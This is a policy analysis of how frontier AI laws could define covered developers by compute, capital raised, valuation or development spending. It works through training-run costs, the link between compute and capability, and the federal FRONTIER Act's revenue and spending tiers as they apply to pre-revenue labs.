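The bill also refers to equity value over a three-year period without saying whether to use the average, the highest or the lowest figure. A company worth $100 million, $200 million and $600 million in successive years would exceed the $250 million threshold on its average value, $300 million, but not on its lowest. On a literal reading, the period ends before the most recent fiscal year, so it might take more than a year for a sudden rise in value to count.

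The bill handles market slumps better. A company that has met the conditions at any time in the previous three years remains covered, so a fall in its share price would not immediately free it from its duties. A law on frontier AI could use the same rule.

SSI's last known valuation is 128 times the bill's main threshold. But the bill would apply to SSI only if the company used automated systems for decisions such as hiring, or supplied such systems to others. It would then have to assess those systems, not the models it was building in its research.

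## Do capital raised and computing power secured predict capability?

Capital and computing power show what a lab could attempt, but they only weakly predict how capable its models are. A training run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $140 million to $680 million in chip time, so a lab with $1 billion might be able to afford one, though it also has to pay for experiments, staff and data. Even models trained with similar amounts of computing power can differ widely in ability.

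### The cost of 10^26 operations

Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a rated speed of 989 trillion operations a second. No training run reaches that speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. *BYOD* (2026), a paper on converting one kind of language model into another, assumes that developers achieve 40 percent of the rated speed, or about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, it costs about $140 million, twice Heim and Koessler's estimate.

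The 40 percent assumption may be generous. When *BYOD* applies the same method to a real model, LLaDA, it predicts about 77,500 chip-hours, but LLaDA's developers reported 130,000. They apparently got only 24 percent of the rated speed.

Newer chips have much higher rated speeds. Reflection trained Beam on Nvidia's GB300 but, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), reached only about 21 percent of the rated speed in steady training. If that rated speed is 2,250 trillion operations a second, as assumed here, each chip did little more useful work than an H100 running at 40 percent of its own rated speed. A rated speed of 2,500 trillion would lower the GB300 costs in the table below by a tenth.

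Newer chips also cost more to rent. Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to *SpaceX signs pre-IPO deal to provide AI computing to Google* (2026), a news report on SpaceX's stock market filing. That comes to about $11.50 per chip-hour, which the table uses as the price for the GB300.

| Chip and share of rated speed achieved | Useful operations a second | Chip-hours for 10^26 | Price per chip-hour | Cost of the run |
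|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 40% | 4.0 × 10^14 | 69 million | $2.00 | $140 million |
| H100, 24% | 2.4 × 10^14 | 116 million | $2.00 | $230 million |
| GB300, 40% | 9.0 × 10^14 | 31 million | $11.50 | $355 million |
| GB300, 21% | 4.7 × 10^14 | 59 million | $11.50 | $680 million |

The GB300 figures could be too high, since Google signed its contract when chips were scarce and another customer might get a better price. For comparison, The Decoder reports that Arcee AI, a small American startup, trained a model in 33 days for about $20 million on 2,048 B300 chips, which are close relatives of the GB300. Arcee paid around $12 per chip per hour if all of that money went on chips, and less if some went on data and staff.

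All four figures cover a single successful run and leave out failed runs, salaries, training data and the experiments a lab uses to choose which run to attempt. Reflection started from 245 billion raw web pages and trained a series of small models to test each proposed change before training Beam. It also ran about 1.3 billion sandboxes, isolated computing environments where the model practiced tasks, and Marshall reports that these used up to 883,006 virtual processors at once. A count of training operations includes almost none of this work.

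### What $1 billion to $3 billion could buy

A lab that spent all of its $1 billion on a single training run could pay for between 1.5 × 10^26 and 7 × 10^26 operations, but it would have nothing left for staff or data. If it instead spent half its money on computing and a third of that on the final run, it would have $167 million for the run, enough to reach 10^26 operations at only the lowest of the four costs in the table. These shares are invented but not extravagant. With the same shares, a lab with $3 billion would have $500 million for the run, enough at every cost except the highest.

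So $3 billion would probably pay for a frontier model in the legal sense, and $1 billion might. None of the three labs has announced a training run of that size.

Only Reflection, of the three, has published enough to compare its capital with its training runs. It used 6,144 chips for just under four weeks to pretrain Beam, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It then used about 10,500 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. At Google's price, these two stages would have cost about $130 million, or 3 percent of the $4.6 billion Reflection has raised.

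Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the states' threshold. Reinforcement learning could have added up to 1.2 × 10^25 more if the chips ran as efficiently as in pretraining. They probably ran less efficiently, because much of this stage is spent generating text, which leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

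Beam's total was therefore probably between 3 and 15 percent of the threshold. The technical report shows that the earlier estimate of a quarter, which assumed 5,000 chips working efficiently for two months, was too high. It is also no longer clear that Beam exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25, because that depends on how much of the reinforcement learning counts.

### The labs' computing deals

A computing contract is better evidence of a lab's plans than its bank balance, because a lab has little use for chips except to build and run models. But the chips may not arrive for a year or more, and some contracts are easy to cancel.

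Reflection has the best-documented computing capacity in use. Its $150-million-a-month contract with SpaceX covers GB300 chips in the Colossus 2 data center from July 2026 through 2029, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). The contract totals $6.3 billion over 42 months. But the 90-day notice clause applies after the first three months, so since October Reflection has been firmly committed to only about $450 million at a time, and the rest is closer to an option.

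If Reflection pays the same price per chip as Google, $150 million a month rents about 18,000 chips. At the speed Reflection achieved with Beam, those chips would take about four and a half months to perform 10^26 operations. That is longer than the notice period, so SpaceX could in principle take the chips back partway through such a run. Reflection also has a contract with the cloud company Nebius, worth more than $1 billion and running through 2029. The Next Web's *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius* (2026) says the contract covers the same type of chip.

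eWeek's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Lands Billion-Dollar Google Cloud Deal* describes the Google contract as a source of immediate computing power. Thinking Machines also has a much larger deal for a gigawatt of Nvidia systems, but Nvidia's target for the first installations is early 2027.

If each chip and its cooling needed 2 kilowatts, an illustrative round figure, a gigawatt would power 500,000 chips. Even at Beam's modest speed per chip, they could perform 10^26 operations in about five days. The Next Web's *NVIDIA makes 'significant investment' in Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) puts the cost of the gigawatt commitment at tens of billions of dollars, several times the $2 billion that Thinking Machines is known to have raised. The company will have to find most of that money elsewhere, so the gigawatt should not be treated as capacity it already controls.

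Safe Superintelligence's computing capacity is unknown. Until July 2026 the lab relied mainly on Google's AI chips (TPUs), according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. NVIDIA did not publish the capacity, price or start date for the systems it will supply. The planned tenfold increase could mean going from 2,000 chips to 20,000 or from 20,000 to 200,000. A cluster of 20,000 chips would be about the size of Reflection's, while one of 200,000 could perform 10^26 operations in less than two weeks.

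These contracts also don't show how a lab will divide its chips between training, experiments and serving customers. Thinking Machines plans to use its gigawatt both to train models and to run services for customers, so it could grow mainly as a cloud business, which a regulator could not tell from the size of the contract alone.

### How well computing power predicts performance

Within a single company, more training compute predictably produces a better model. Reflection tested this with what it calls a scaling ladder, a series of models with the same basic design and increasing size. The smaller ones had between about 300 million and 6 billion active parameters, and Beam was the top step. For each model, Reflection measured the loss, which shows how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. It then fitted a curve to the results:

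L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. Because b is negative, the loss falls as compute rises, but extra compute cannot bring it below c. The curve fitted across a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, and Beam's loss matched the prediction.

Reflection used the same curve to measure improvements in method. If a new mixture of training data lets a model reach a certain loss with 10^21 operations, and the curve shows that the old mixture would have needed 1.5 × 10^21, the new mixture has a compute efficiency of 1.5. Reflection treated differences below 5 percent as noise and adopted changes that reliably helped at several sizes. Small gains multiply, so ten independent changes that each improved efficiency by 10 percent would let a lab reach the same loss with about 40 percent of the compute.

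Comparisons between companies are much less orderly, because each has its own data and methods. Thinking Machines used about 1.1 × 10^25 operations to pretrain Inkling, more than three times as many as Reflection used to pretrain Beam. Yet Beam scored higher on 12 of the 16 tests for which Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* gives results for both models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which measures how well a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer, Beam scored 80.1 percent and Inkling 63.8 percent. Inkling did better on two tests of factual knowledge, perhaps because a larger model trained on more text can remember more.

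Reflection chose these tests and had an obvious interest in the outcome. Beam is also about three months newer. Its long period of reinforcement learning may have closed much of the gap in total compute, so the comparison is better evidence against measuring pretraining compute alone than against measuring compute at all.

The same report compares eight open models from seven developers. It lists their active parameters, one of the two main factors in training compute, but not the compute itself. The table below shows each model's active parameters and its scores on Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects.

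| Model | Active parameters | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Humanity's Last Exam, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16 billion | 90.6% | 39.1% |
| Beam | 23.4 billion | 80.1% | 36.0% |
| GLM 5.2 | 40 billion | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| GLM 5.3 | 40 billion | 88.2% | 42.3% |
| Inkling | 41 billion | 63.8% | 29.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion | 56.4% | 26.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 95 billion | 86.6% | 43.6% |
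| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 88.3% | 46.9% |

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from −1 (exact opposites) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect match). The correlation between active parameters and benchmark scores is −0.14 for Terminal-Bench and 0.37 for Humanity's Last Exam. Neither figure means much, because there are only eight models, and they were released at different times and trained on different amounts of data. The largest also has only about six times as many active parameters as the smallest. Compute predicts performance well across a 10,000-fold range, but among models of broadly similar size, differences in data and method can easily outweigh it.

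GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, has the same number of parameters as the company's GLM 5.2, but it scored 61 percent on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, compared with 44 percent for GLM 5.2. Z.ai may have used much more compute in later stages of training, better methods, or both.

Data can also change which abilities a model has. Before the final stages of training, Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro did almost equally well on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, scoring 90.3 and 90.2 percent. On problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, Beam scored 63.7 percent and DeepSeek's model 1.9 percent, even though DeepSeek's has twice as many active parameters. Reflection attributes Beam's strength in such subjects to its emphasis on math, science and code. Some of the gap may come from how Reflection ran the tests, but it is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

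The abilities that matter for a law about catastrophic risk are specific ones, and they depend on training data as well as computing power. Reflection filtered harmful content out of Beam's pretraining data. A lab that instead sought out virology material could produce a much more dangerous model with the same number of operations.

### Rich developers that fell behind and cheap models that did well

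xAI had more computing power than almost any other developer and still could not keep it fully occupied. Its Grok 4 used the largest training run Epoch AI knew of, and the first of its Colossus data centers holds more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which rents out computing power at Colossus to Anthropic for about $1.25 billion a month, as well as to Google and Reflection. The Next Web (2026) says SpaceX turned to renting partly because it could not make the data center work for its own models. Having the chips evidently did not give xAI enough good uses for them.

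Meta is far richer than any pre-revenue lab, and in October it released Muse Spark Open, which it calls the most capable American open-weight model. The model uses 42 billion active parameters, nearly twice as many as Beam. But Marshall notes that, by the companies' own scores, neither model matched the best Chinese ones on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Nvidia can presumably get more of its own chips than anyone else, but its Nemotron 3 Ultra came last of the eight models on both tests in the table.

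Arcee is the best-documented case of a cheap model. The company had raised about $40 million in total, less than a hundredth of Reflection's capital, and spent roughly half of it on one model with about 400 billion parameters. If its chips ran at the same speed as Reflection's, the main run took about 2.8 × 10^24 operations, not far below Beam's pretraining. A prediction of the two runs' relative size based on capital raised would therefore have been wrong by a factor of nearly 100. Arcee's chief technology officer called the result the strongest open model from outside China "on many axes", but that is the company's own assessment, and later American models have probably overtaken it.

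DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is harder to interpret. It had the fewest active parameters of the eight models and the highest score on Terminal-Bench, so it is cheap to run for its ability. But DeepSeek may have spent heavily on experiments, data or reinforcement learning to develop it.

These examples come from labs that people were already writing about, so we can't tell from them how often money fails to produce a capable model. A lab with $40 million can build a good model, but it could not pay for a training run of 10^26 operations at any of the costs in the table. Capital is therefore more useful for ruling labs out than for identifying the dangerous ones.

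### Training after pretraining

The state laws' threshold comes from a period when developers improved models mostly by making pretraining runs larger. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that AI laws rely too heavily on that trend continuing. Large pretraining runs are easy to regulate because they need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, and only a few companies can afford them. If progress comes from other methods, there may be more companies to watch and fewer obvious signs of what they are doing.

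When Caputo wrote in early 2025, several leading labs had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large training runs, and one suggested cause was a shortage of text. Caputo cites an estimate that the world has around 300 trillion tokens of text, and leading models were then using about 15 trillion. Pretraining has kept growing despite the shortage, with Inkling using 45 trillion tokens. But Reflection had to reuse material for Beam, and only 13.7 trillion of Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens were distinct.

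Caputo's point about other methods has held up better. In 2024, Heim and Koessler could reasonably leave out fine-tuning because it usually added about 1 percent to a model's training compute. Two years later, Reflection used about 70 percent more chip time for Beam's main reinforcement learning run than for its pretraining, and Beam's test scores were still rising when the run ended. A threshold that covered only pretraining would have missed most of the chip time used for the two combined.

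California's law counts compute used for reinforcement learning, but the total is harder to calculate than for pretraining. Beam made more than 100 million attempts at tasks, and the compute used to generate them could reasonably count as either training or ordinary use. Reflection also trained separate teacher models for different skills, then combined their abilities in the final Beam. A lab that does this would have to decide whether to include the teachers' compute. Because of these choices, two companies could train in the same way and honestly report quite different totals.

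Reasoning methods add a further problem because they move some of the computing from training to use. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and writing more steps often lets it solve harder problems. Reflection lets users set Beam's effort level, and on DeepSWE the higher settings produced better results at a higher cost, although the number of training operations is the same at every setting. A lab with a lot of computing power can therefore get more out of a model than a customer running the same files on a few chips, which is one reason a lab's total capacity matters even after training ends.

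### Distillation and more efficient designs

Distillation lets a developer benefit from computing that another company paid for. The developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, much as Thinking Machines did in the last phase of training Inkling. The new model's training compute total excludes the operations used to train the older model, even though the new model gains some of the older one's ability.

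Under the current state laws, a model distilled from a frontier model could fall below the threshold while keeping much of its teacher's ability. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note in *Beyond FLOPs* that New York's original RAISE Act covered such models and California's law did not. New York's law no longer does, because the March 2026 amendment defines a frontier model by computing operations alone.

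More efficient designs have a similar effect. Beam has a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token. Using all of them would take about 21 times as many operations per token. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also mention Griffin, an experimental Google DeepMind model that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens.

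Some regulators have recognized that one computing threshold cannot suit every kind of model. President Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The US Treasury's rule on American investment in Chinese AI prohibits certain deals at 10^24 operations for such models and 10^25 for others. The state laws have no lower threshold for biology, and because they cover only general-purpose models, a specialized biological model might fall outside them however large it is.

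Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also worry that a threshold could lead developers to stop training just below it, which might leave models with faults that more training would have fixed. This seems unlikely for a pre-revenue lab under current state laws, because crossing 10^26 operations triggers only the lighter duties, and few labs would accept a weaker model to avoid publishing seven basic facts.

### Why fixed thresholds age

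Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn think it highly likely that models trained with fewer operations will rival or replace today's leaders and make the existing thresholds obsolete. Even moderate gains in efficiency could do this within a few years. If the compute needed to match a particular model fell threefold a year, a rate chosen only for illustration, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year, 1.1 × 10^25 the year after and 3.7 × 10^24 in the third year. The third figure is close to what Reflection used to pretrain Beam.

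A fixed threshold therefore produces more errors of both kinds over time. More developers cross it with models behind the frontier (false positives), and more developers below it match the models that first worried legislators (false negatives). Raising the threshold would reduce false positives but increase false negatives, and lowering it would do the opposite.

A threshold in dollars ages differently, because each year the same amount of money buys more operations and better methods. If legislators decided today that a lab with $1 billion in capital could build a dangerous model, a lab with a small fraction of that might be able to build the same model in two or three years. By then, though, $1 billion might not be enough to compete with the leading labs.

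Legislators can revise a number in a statute, but usually slowly. California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to assess the definition of a frontier model by January 1, 2027. For a pre-revenue lab, the most useful change might be a rule based on how its models perform as well as how many operations it used to train them. A lab can estimate its compute before training starts, but it can't test a model's abilities until the model is at least partly trained, so officials would still need a simpler measure to decide which labs to ask for test results.

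## Would a test based on development spending do better?

A test based on development spending would cover a well-funded lab before it had any customers, because it counts money from investors as well as money from sales once the lab spends it. It is harder to apply than a revenue test, since someone has to decide which costs count. A federal bill introduced in July 2026 includes a spending test, but its heavier duties apply only to labs that also meet a revenue test, so a lab with no sales would still avoid them.

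Development spending is what a company pays to build, train and test AI models, however its accountants record the cost. Unlike capital raised, it excludes money a lab has not spent.

### The $1 billion proposal

Dean Ball, a policy writer, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, made a detailed case for a spending test in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (July 2025). They argue that laws on frontier AI should apply to a company because of its own characteristics, not those of a particular model. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. The research must aim at models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least about as well as a typical person.

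The wording has no revenue condition. If a lab planned to spend $1.2 billion of its investors' money in a year, the law would cover it from January. Ball and Ramakrishnan present the wording as an illustration and suggest variations, such as counting only spending on computing power.

Ball and Ramakrishnan favor a spending threshold mainly because AI models change faster than the companies that build them. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that reasoned before answering and beat many larger models at coding and math. They think it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a compute threshold set at that level would have missed it. A spending threshold could have covered OpenAI whatever the size of its latest model. They also expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates, and they think legislators without technical training can follow company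 budgets more easily than changes in training methods.

Some risks also come from how a company works as a whole. A spy might steal a powerful training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A developer might own a very capable model with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model with that knowledge, which together could do harm that neither could do alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with American regulation of drugs and banks. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, but they often supervise banks as whole companies because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. The comparison with banks suits a lab like Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which has no product for regulators to examine.

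Ball and Ramakrishnan also considered basing duties directly on dangerous capabilities, but they worried that developers would then have a reason not to look for them. A spending test avoids this problem because a company has to keep track of its costs anyway.

A high threshold would spare smaller companies and let regulators concentrate on the leading developers, of which there were five to ten in the United States in 2025 by Ball and Ramakrishnan's estimate. Appenzeller and Perault also want to protect startups, but they oppose thresholds based on development costs because a startup must spend heavily to compete. The two sides seem to disagree about whether a startup that can spend $1 billion a year still needs protection. Based on the cost estimates above, such a startup could easily afford to comply.

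### Dividing a lab to avoid the test

A lab could try to avoid a spending test by setting up several companies and dividing its research costs among them, so that none spends more than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already has ways to deal with this:

- Courts can hold owners responsible for the debts of a company that exists only on paper.
- Bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies.
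- Labor law can treat several connected companies as one employer.
- Banking regulators look at whether companies are under common control.

They add that evasion would be especially obvious in AI because so few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier. This is convincing for OpenAI or Anthropic but less so for SSI, because outsiders know too little about SSI's work to notice if part of it moved to another company.

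A law can make splitting less useful by adding together the spending of related companies. Ball's own draft bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), would require developers to publish a safety framework once they and their affiliates had spent $1 billion on frontier AI research within 36 months. A company that holds 25 percent of the votes in another counts as its affiliate, even if it does not run the business.

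The 25 percent rule would be hard to avoid, but it could also cover small startups because of who invests in them. If a chip maker that spends $2 billion a year on general-purpose AI research bought 25 percent of the votes in a lab that had spent $100 million, the lab would exceed the threshold immediately. If the chip maker bought 24 percent and had no other controlling influence, the lab would count only its own $100 million.

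The 36-month period in Ball's draft also covers a case that Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording misses. A lab that spent $900 million every year would never qualify under their annual test, but it would qualify early in its second year under Ball's draft.

### The "Ilya loophole"

Congress first considered a version that would have exempted pre-revenue labs. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It used the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations and added two revenue tests. A company counted as a frontier developer only if it and its affiliates had earned more than $50 million in the previous calendar year, and as a large one only if they had earned more than $500 million, according to *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, a note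 by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

*Frontier AI Goes Federal* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) points out that the state laws have no equivalent of the $50 million floor. Under the draft, a lab with no sales could have trained a frontier model without having to report even a serious safety incident. The draft would also have suspended, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI development, and the Future of Privacy Forum expected this to affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most. A pre-revenue lab could therefore have lost its light duties under state law without taking on any federal ones.

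One commentator called this gap the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company SSI had enough money to train a frontier model but no revenue. The draft's whistleblower protection would have done little to close it. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) notes that the draft protected only employees who reported a violation of federal law. An employee of an exempt lab who thought its model was dangerous might have had no violation to report.

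### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It has no revenue floor for its basic duties and adds development spending to the test for its heavier ones. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, which every developer in the table must pass.

| Class of developer | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
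|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each model it deploys; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | The same, plus a safety framework, a yearly audit, regular summaries of risk from internal use, and registration |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same, plus continuing assessment by a licensed independent organization |

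Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the bill, argued that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The government would learn more about a pre-revenue lab under the basic duties than it does under the state laws. A lab would have to report stolen model weights or a loss of control even if no one had been hurt, whereas under the state laws these count as critical safety incidents only if they cause death or injury. Unlike the state laws, the bill would impose civil penalties on a lab with no sales, up to $1 million for each day it failed to report an incident. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the lab used it only internally.

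The "Ilya loophole" is fixed only for the basic duties, though the commentator who named it considered it fixed. A developer counts as large or very large only if it meets both the revenue and spending conditions, so a lab that had spent $20 billion and earned nothing would be neither. It would not need a safety framework or an audit, and if it never deployed its model, it would not have to publish anything about the model.

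This exemption would matter more than the similar one in the state laws because the federal duties would be stronger. Bullock complains that xAI meets California's requirements with a bare-bones safety framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, but a lab without revenue would not have to meet them.

The revenue condition is easy to meet once a lab begins to sell. The lab needs $50 million over 36 months, an average of about $17 million a year, which is one-thirtieth of the states' annual threshold. An affiliate's revenue would count too.

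A lab with no sales could meet the bill's revenue condition through interest, because the bill, like the state laws, does not define gross revenues. At 4 percent interest, a lab that kept $1 billion in the bank would earn $50 million in 15 months, so if interest counts, SSI might meet the condition without any sales.

### When each test would take effect

The spending proposals start to apply at quite different times. Suppose each became law by the end of 2026. From January 2027, a lab spends $100 million a month developing a frontier model. In January 2028, it also starts selling a service that earns $5 million a month.

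| Test | Date the lab qualifies | Safety framework due |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording | January 2027, because it plans to spend $1.2 billion that year | Not specified |
| Ball's draft bill | End of October 2027 | Late August 2028, if auditors finish the 2027 accounts at the end of April |
| FRONTIER Act, if it had only the spending condition | November 1, 2027 | January 30, 2028 |
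| FRONTIER Act as introduced | December 1, 2028 | March 1, 2029 |

In this example, the revenue condition in the FRONTIER Act delays the heavier duties by 13 months, and the lab has spent $2.3 billion by the time it qualifies. If the lab never sold anything, it would never qualify. With revenue of $60 million a year, it would also be far below the threshold in the state laws.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording applies soonest because it includes planned spending, but an official would have to find out what the lab planned. A signed computing contract would be good evidence, but weaker if the lab could cancel it at short notice, as Reflection can.

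Ball's draft is slower because it gives a newly qualifying developer 120 days to publish a framework, counted from when its audited accounts first show that it has reached the threshold. This gives officials a verified number, but the lab in the example would not have to publish until ten months after reaching $1 billion. The draft also sets no clear deadline for a private company without audited accounts.

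### Thresholds that officials can only raise

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the FRONTIER Act's thresholds at least every two years. The official could issue regulations to raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds, but could not lower them.

Letting the official raise the thresholds but not lower them fits badly with the official's other instructions. The thresholds are supposed to cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking account of progress in chips and training methods. If such progress let a lab build a dangerous model for $300 million, the $1 billion spending threshold would be too high. The official could raise a threshold that covered too many harmless companies, but only Congress could lower one or remove the revenue condition.

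### The bill's prospects

The FRONTIER Act is not law and may soon expire. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, had been pressing for a committee session that month to amend and advance the bill. He also wanted to add rules on containing models in response to the Hugging Face incident, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

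Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) reported in September that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a bipartisan AI safety bill. That bill could use a different test, but it is not clear whether it would classify developers by size at all.

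### Deciding which costs count

A company can look up its revenue, but it may have to work out how much of its spending went to AI development. Computing costs are the hardest to divide, because developers often use the same chips to train models and to serve customers.

The proposals handle shared costs differently. The FRONTIER Act counts amounts "attributable to" AI development, training, security or evaluation, while Ball's draft counts spending that is "predominantly attributable" to frontier AI research and development. Suppose a lab pays $1.5 billion for computing over three years and uses 60 percent of that computing for research and training. The FRONTIER Act would probably count $900 million, which is below the threshold, while Ball's draft could count the whole $1.5 billion. If the lab used only 40 percent for research and training, the FRONTIER Act would count $600 million and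 Ball's draft might count nothing.

Detailed regulations could settle such questions. Bullock considers the Commerce Department's experience writing regulations one of the main advantages of a federal law over state ones. But the FRONTIER Act's section on rulemaking does not mention how to divide shared costs.

This problem is smallest for pre-revenue labs. SSI has no customers to serve, so nearly all of its computing must go to research and training. A spending test is therefore easiest to apply to the companies that a revenue test misses. The figures are harder to work out for Google, but a revenue test already covers it.

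Appenzeller and Perault's objection about models that several companies paid for is also less of a problem for a test of company spending, because it counts what each company spent and doesn't need a total for the model.

Accountants normally treat the chips a lab buys as an asset and spread the cost over the years the lab expects to use them. If a lab paid $1.2 billion for chips and spread the cost over five years, only $720 million would appear as an expense in the first three years. The FRONTIER Act would count the full $1.2 billion, because it disregards how a company records its spending for accounting or tax purposes. Ball's draft refers to expenditures recognized under standard American accounting rules, so a lab could argue for the lower number.

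### Computing paid for with shares

A lab can pay for computing with its own shares instead of cash. The FRONTIER Act counts amounts "paid or incurred", which probably includes such deals, but officials would have to decide what the shares were worth. If a lab gave a cloud company 2 percent of its shares for a year of computing, the cost would be $600 million at a valuation of $30 billion but $300 million at $15 billion. The spending test would then have the same weaknesses as a valuation test.

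The problem arises if an investor provides computing credits without a stated price, but not if it buys shares for cash that the lab then spends on the investor's chips, because that purchase has a price. New York's June 2025 version of the RAISE Act avoided the problem for the final training run by valuing its computing at average published cloud prices. A federal regulation could do the same for all the computing a lab uses, including discounted computing and chips that a parent company supplies at cost.

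### Checking a private lab's spending

Officials would have trouble checking a private lab's spending figures. The lab would decide for itself whether it had reached $1 billion, and would not have to register if it decided it had not. The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department access to audit reports, but only developers that already count as large have to hire auditors. Those audits examine whether a developer follows its safety framework, not whether it has calculated its spending correctly.

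A regulator could use suppliers' records to check a lab's spending. Only a few companies sell computing on this scale, and they know how much each customer pays them. Reflection's SpaceX contract alone would bring its spending to $1 billion in about seven months, so a regulator could establish most of its spending from one supplier's invoices. Spending on salaries and data would be harder to check, but it would seldom change the test's result for a lab that buys so much computing.

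The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate also needs correcting. Read literally, it covers only companies that control one another "through an intermediary", whereas the state laws also cover direct control. If a rich company owned a lab directly, it might argue that the parent's revenue and spending did not count, and a lab with no sales could then avoid the heavier duties. This is probably a drafting mistake, and Congress could fix it by adding a few words.

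The bill counts money spent on security and evaluation, so a lab just below the $1 billion threshold could face heavier duties because it paid for more safety tests. The effect would be small, since $5 million of extra testing is 0.5 percent of the threshold. Excluding these costs could cause more trouble, because labs would have a reason to relabel ordinary research as safety work.

### Labs that spend less than $1 billion

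An efficient lab could train a frontier model and still spend less than $1 billion. A lab that trains a model with 10^26 operations would spend between $840 million and $4.1 billion in total if its main training run took a sixth of its spending, as in the earlier example. That share is only illustrative, but the range suggests that most labs training a frontier model today would reach the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold. If training costs halved, the range would be $420 million to about $2 billion, and more labs would stay below the threshold.

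If its research succeeds, Flapping Airplanes could build very capable models without spending $1 billion in any three-year period. If those models also needed fewer than 10^26 operations, the lab would not have even the FRONTIER Act's basic duties.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous capabilities could spread so widely that models well behind the best could help many people build biological weapons, and they admit they have no very good answer. If only a manageable number of companies could build such models, lawmakers could write a separate law for those companies. Otherwise, Ball and Ramakrishnan would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using advanced AI for defense. They still want special rules for the biggest spenders, because the most advanced systems will have risks of their own.

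Other proposals from 2026 do not use a dollar amount. Brundage and colleagues' January paper on auditing uses a one-year definition of frontier AI that would include a lab with a leading model, however little the lab had spent. The standard would rise as AI improved, but it is hard to apply to a lab as secretive as SSI. H.R. 9363, a House bill on voluntary reporting by AI developers, leaves the definition of frontier AI to the director of a federal testing center. The director could respond quickly to a cheap but dangerous new method, but a secretive lab would not have to take part.

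Lawmakers could also combine spending with other measures. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, for example, a rule that covers a developer if it meets either of two conditions, or only if it meets both. Under the first approach, California could treat a frontier developer as large if it had either $500 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in recent development spending. This would add labs funded mainly by investors without exempting any company that the law now covers.

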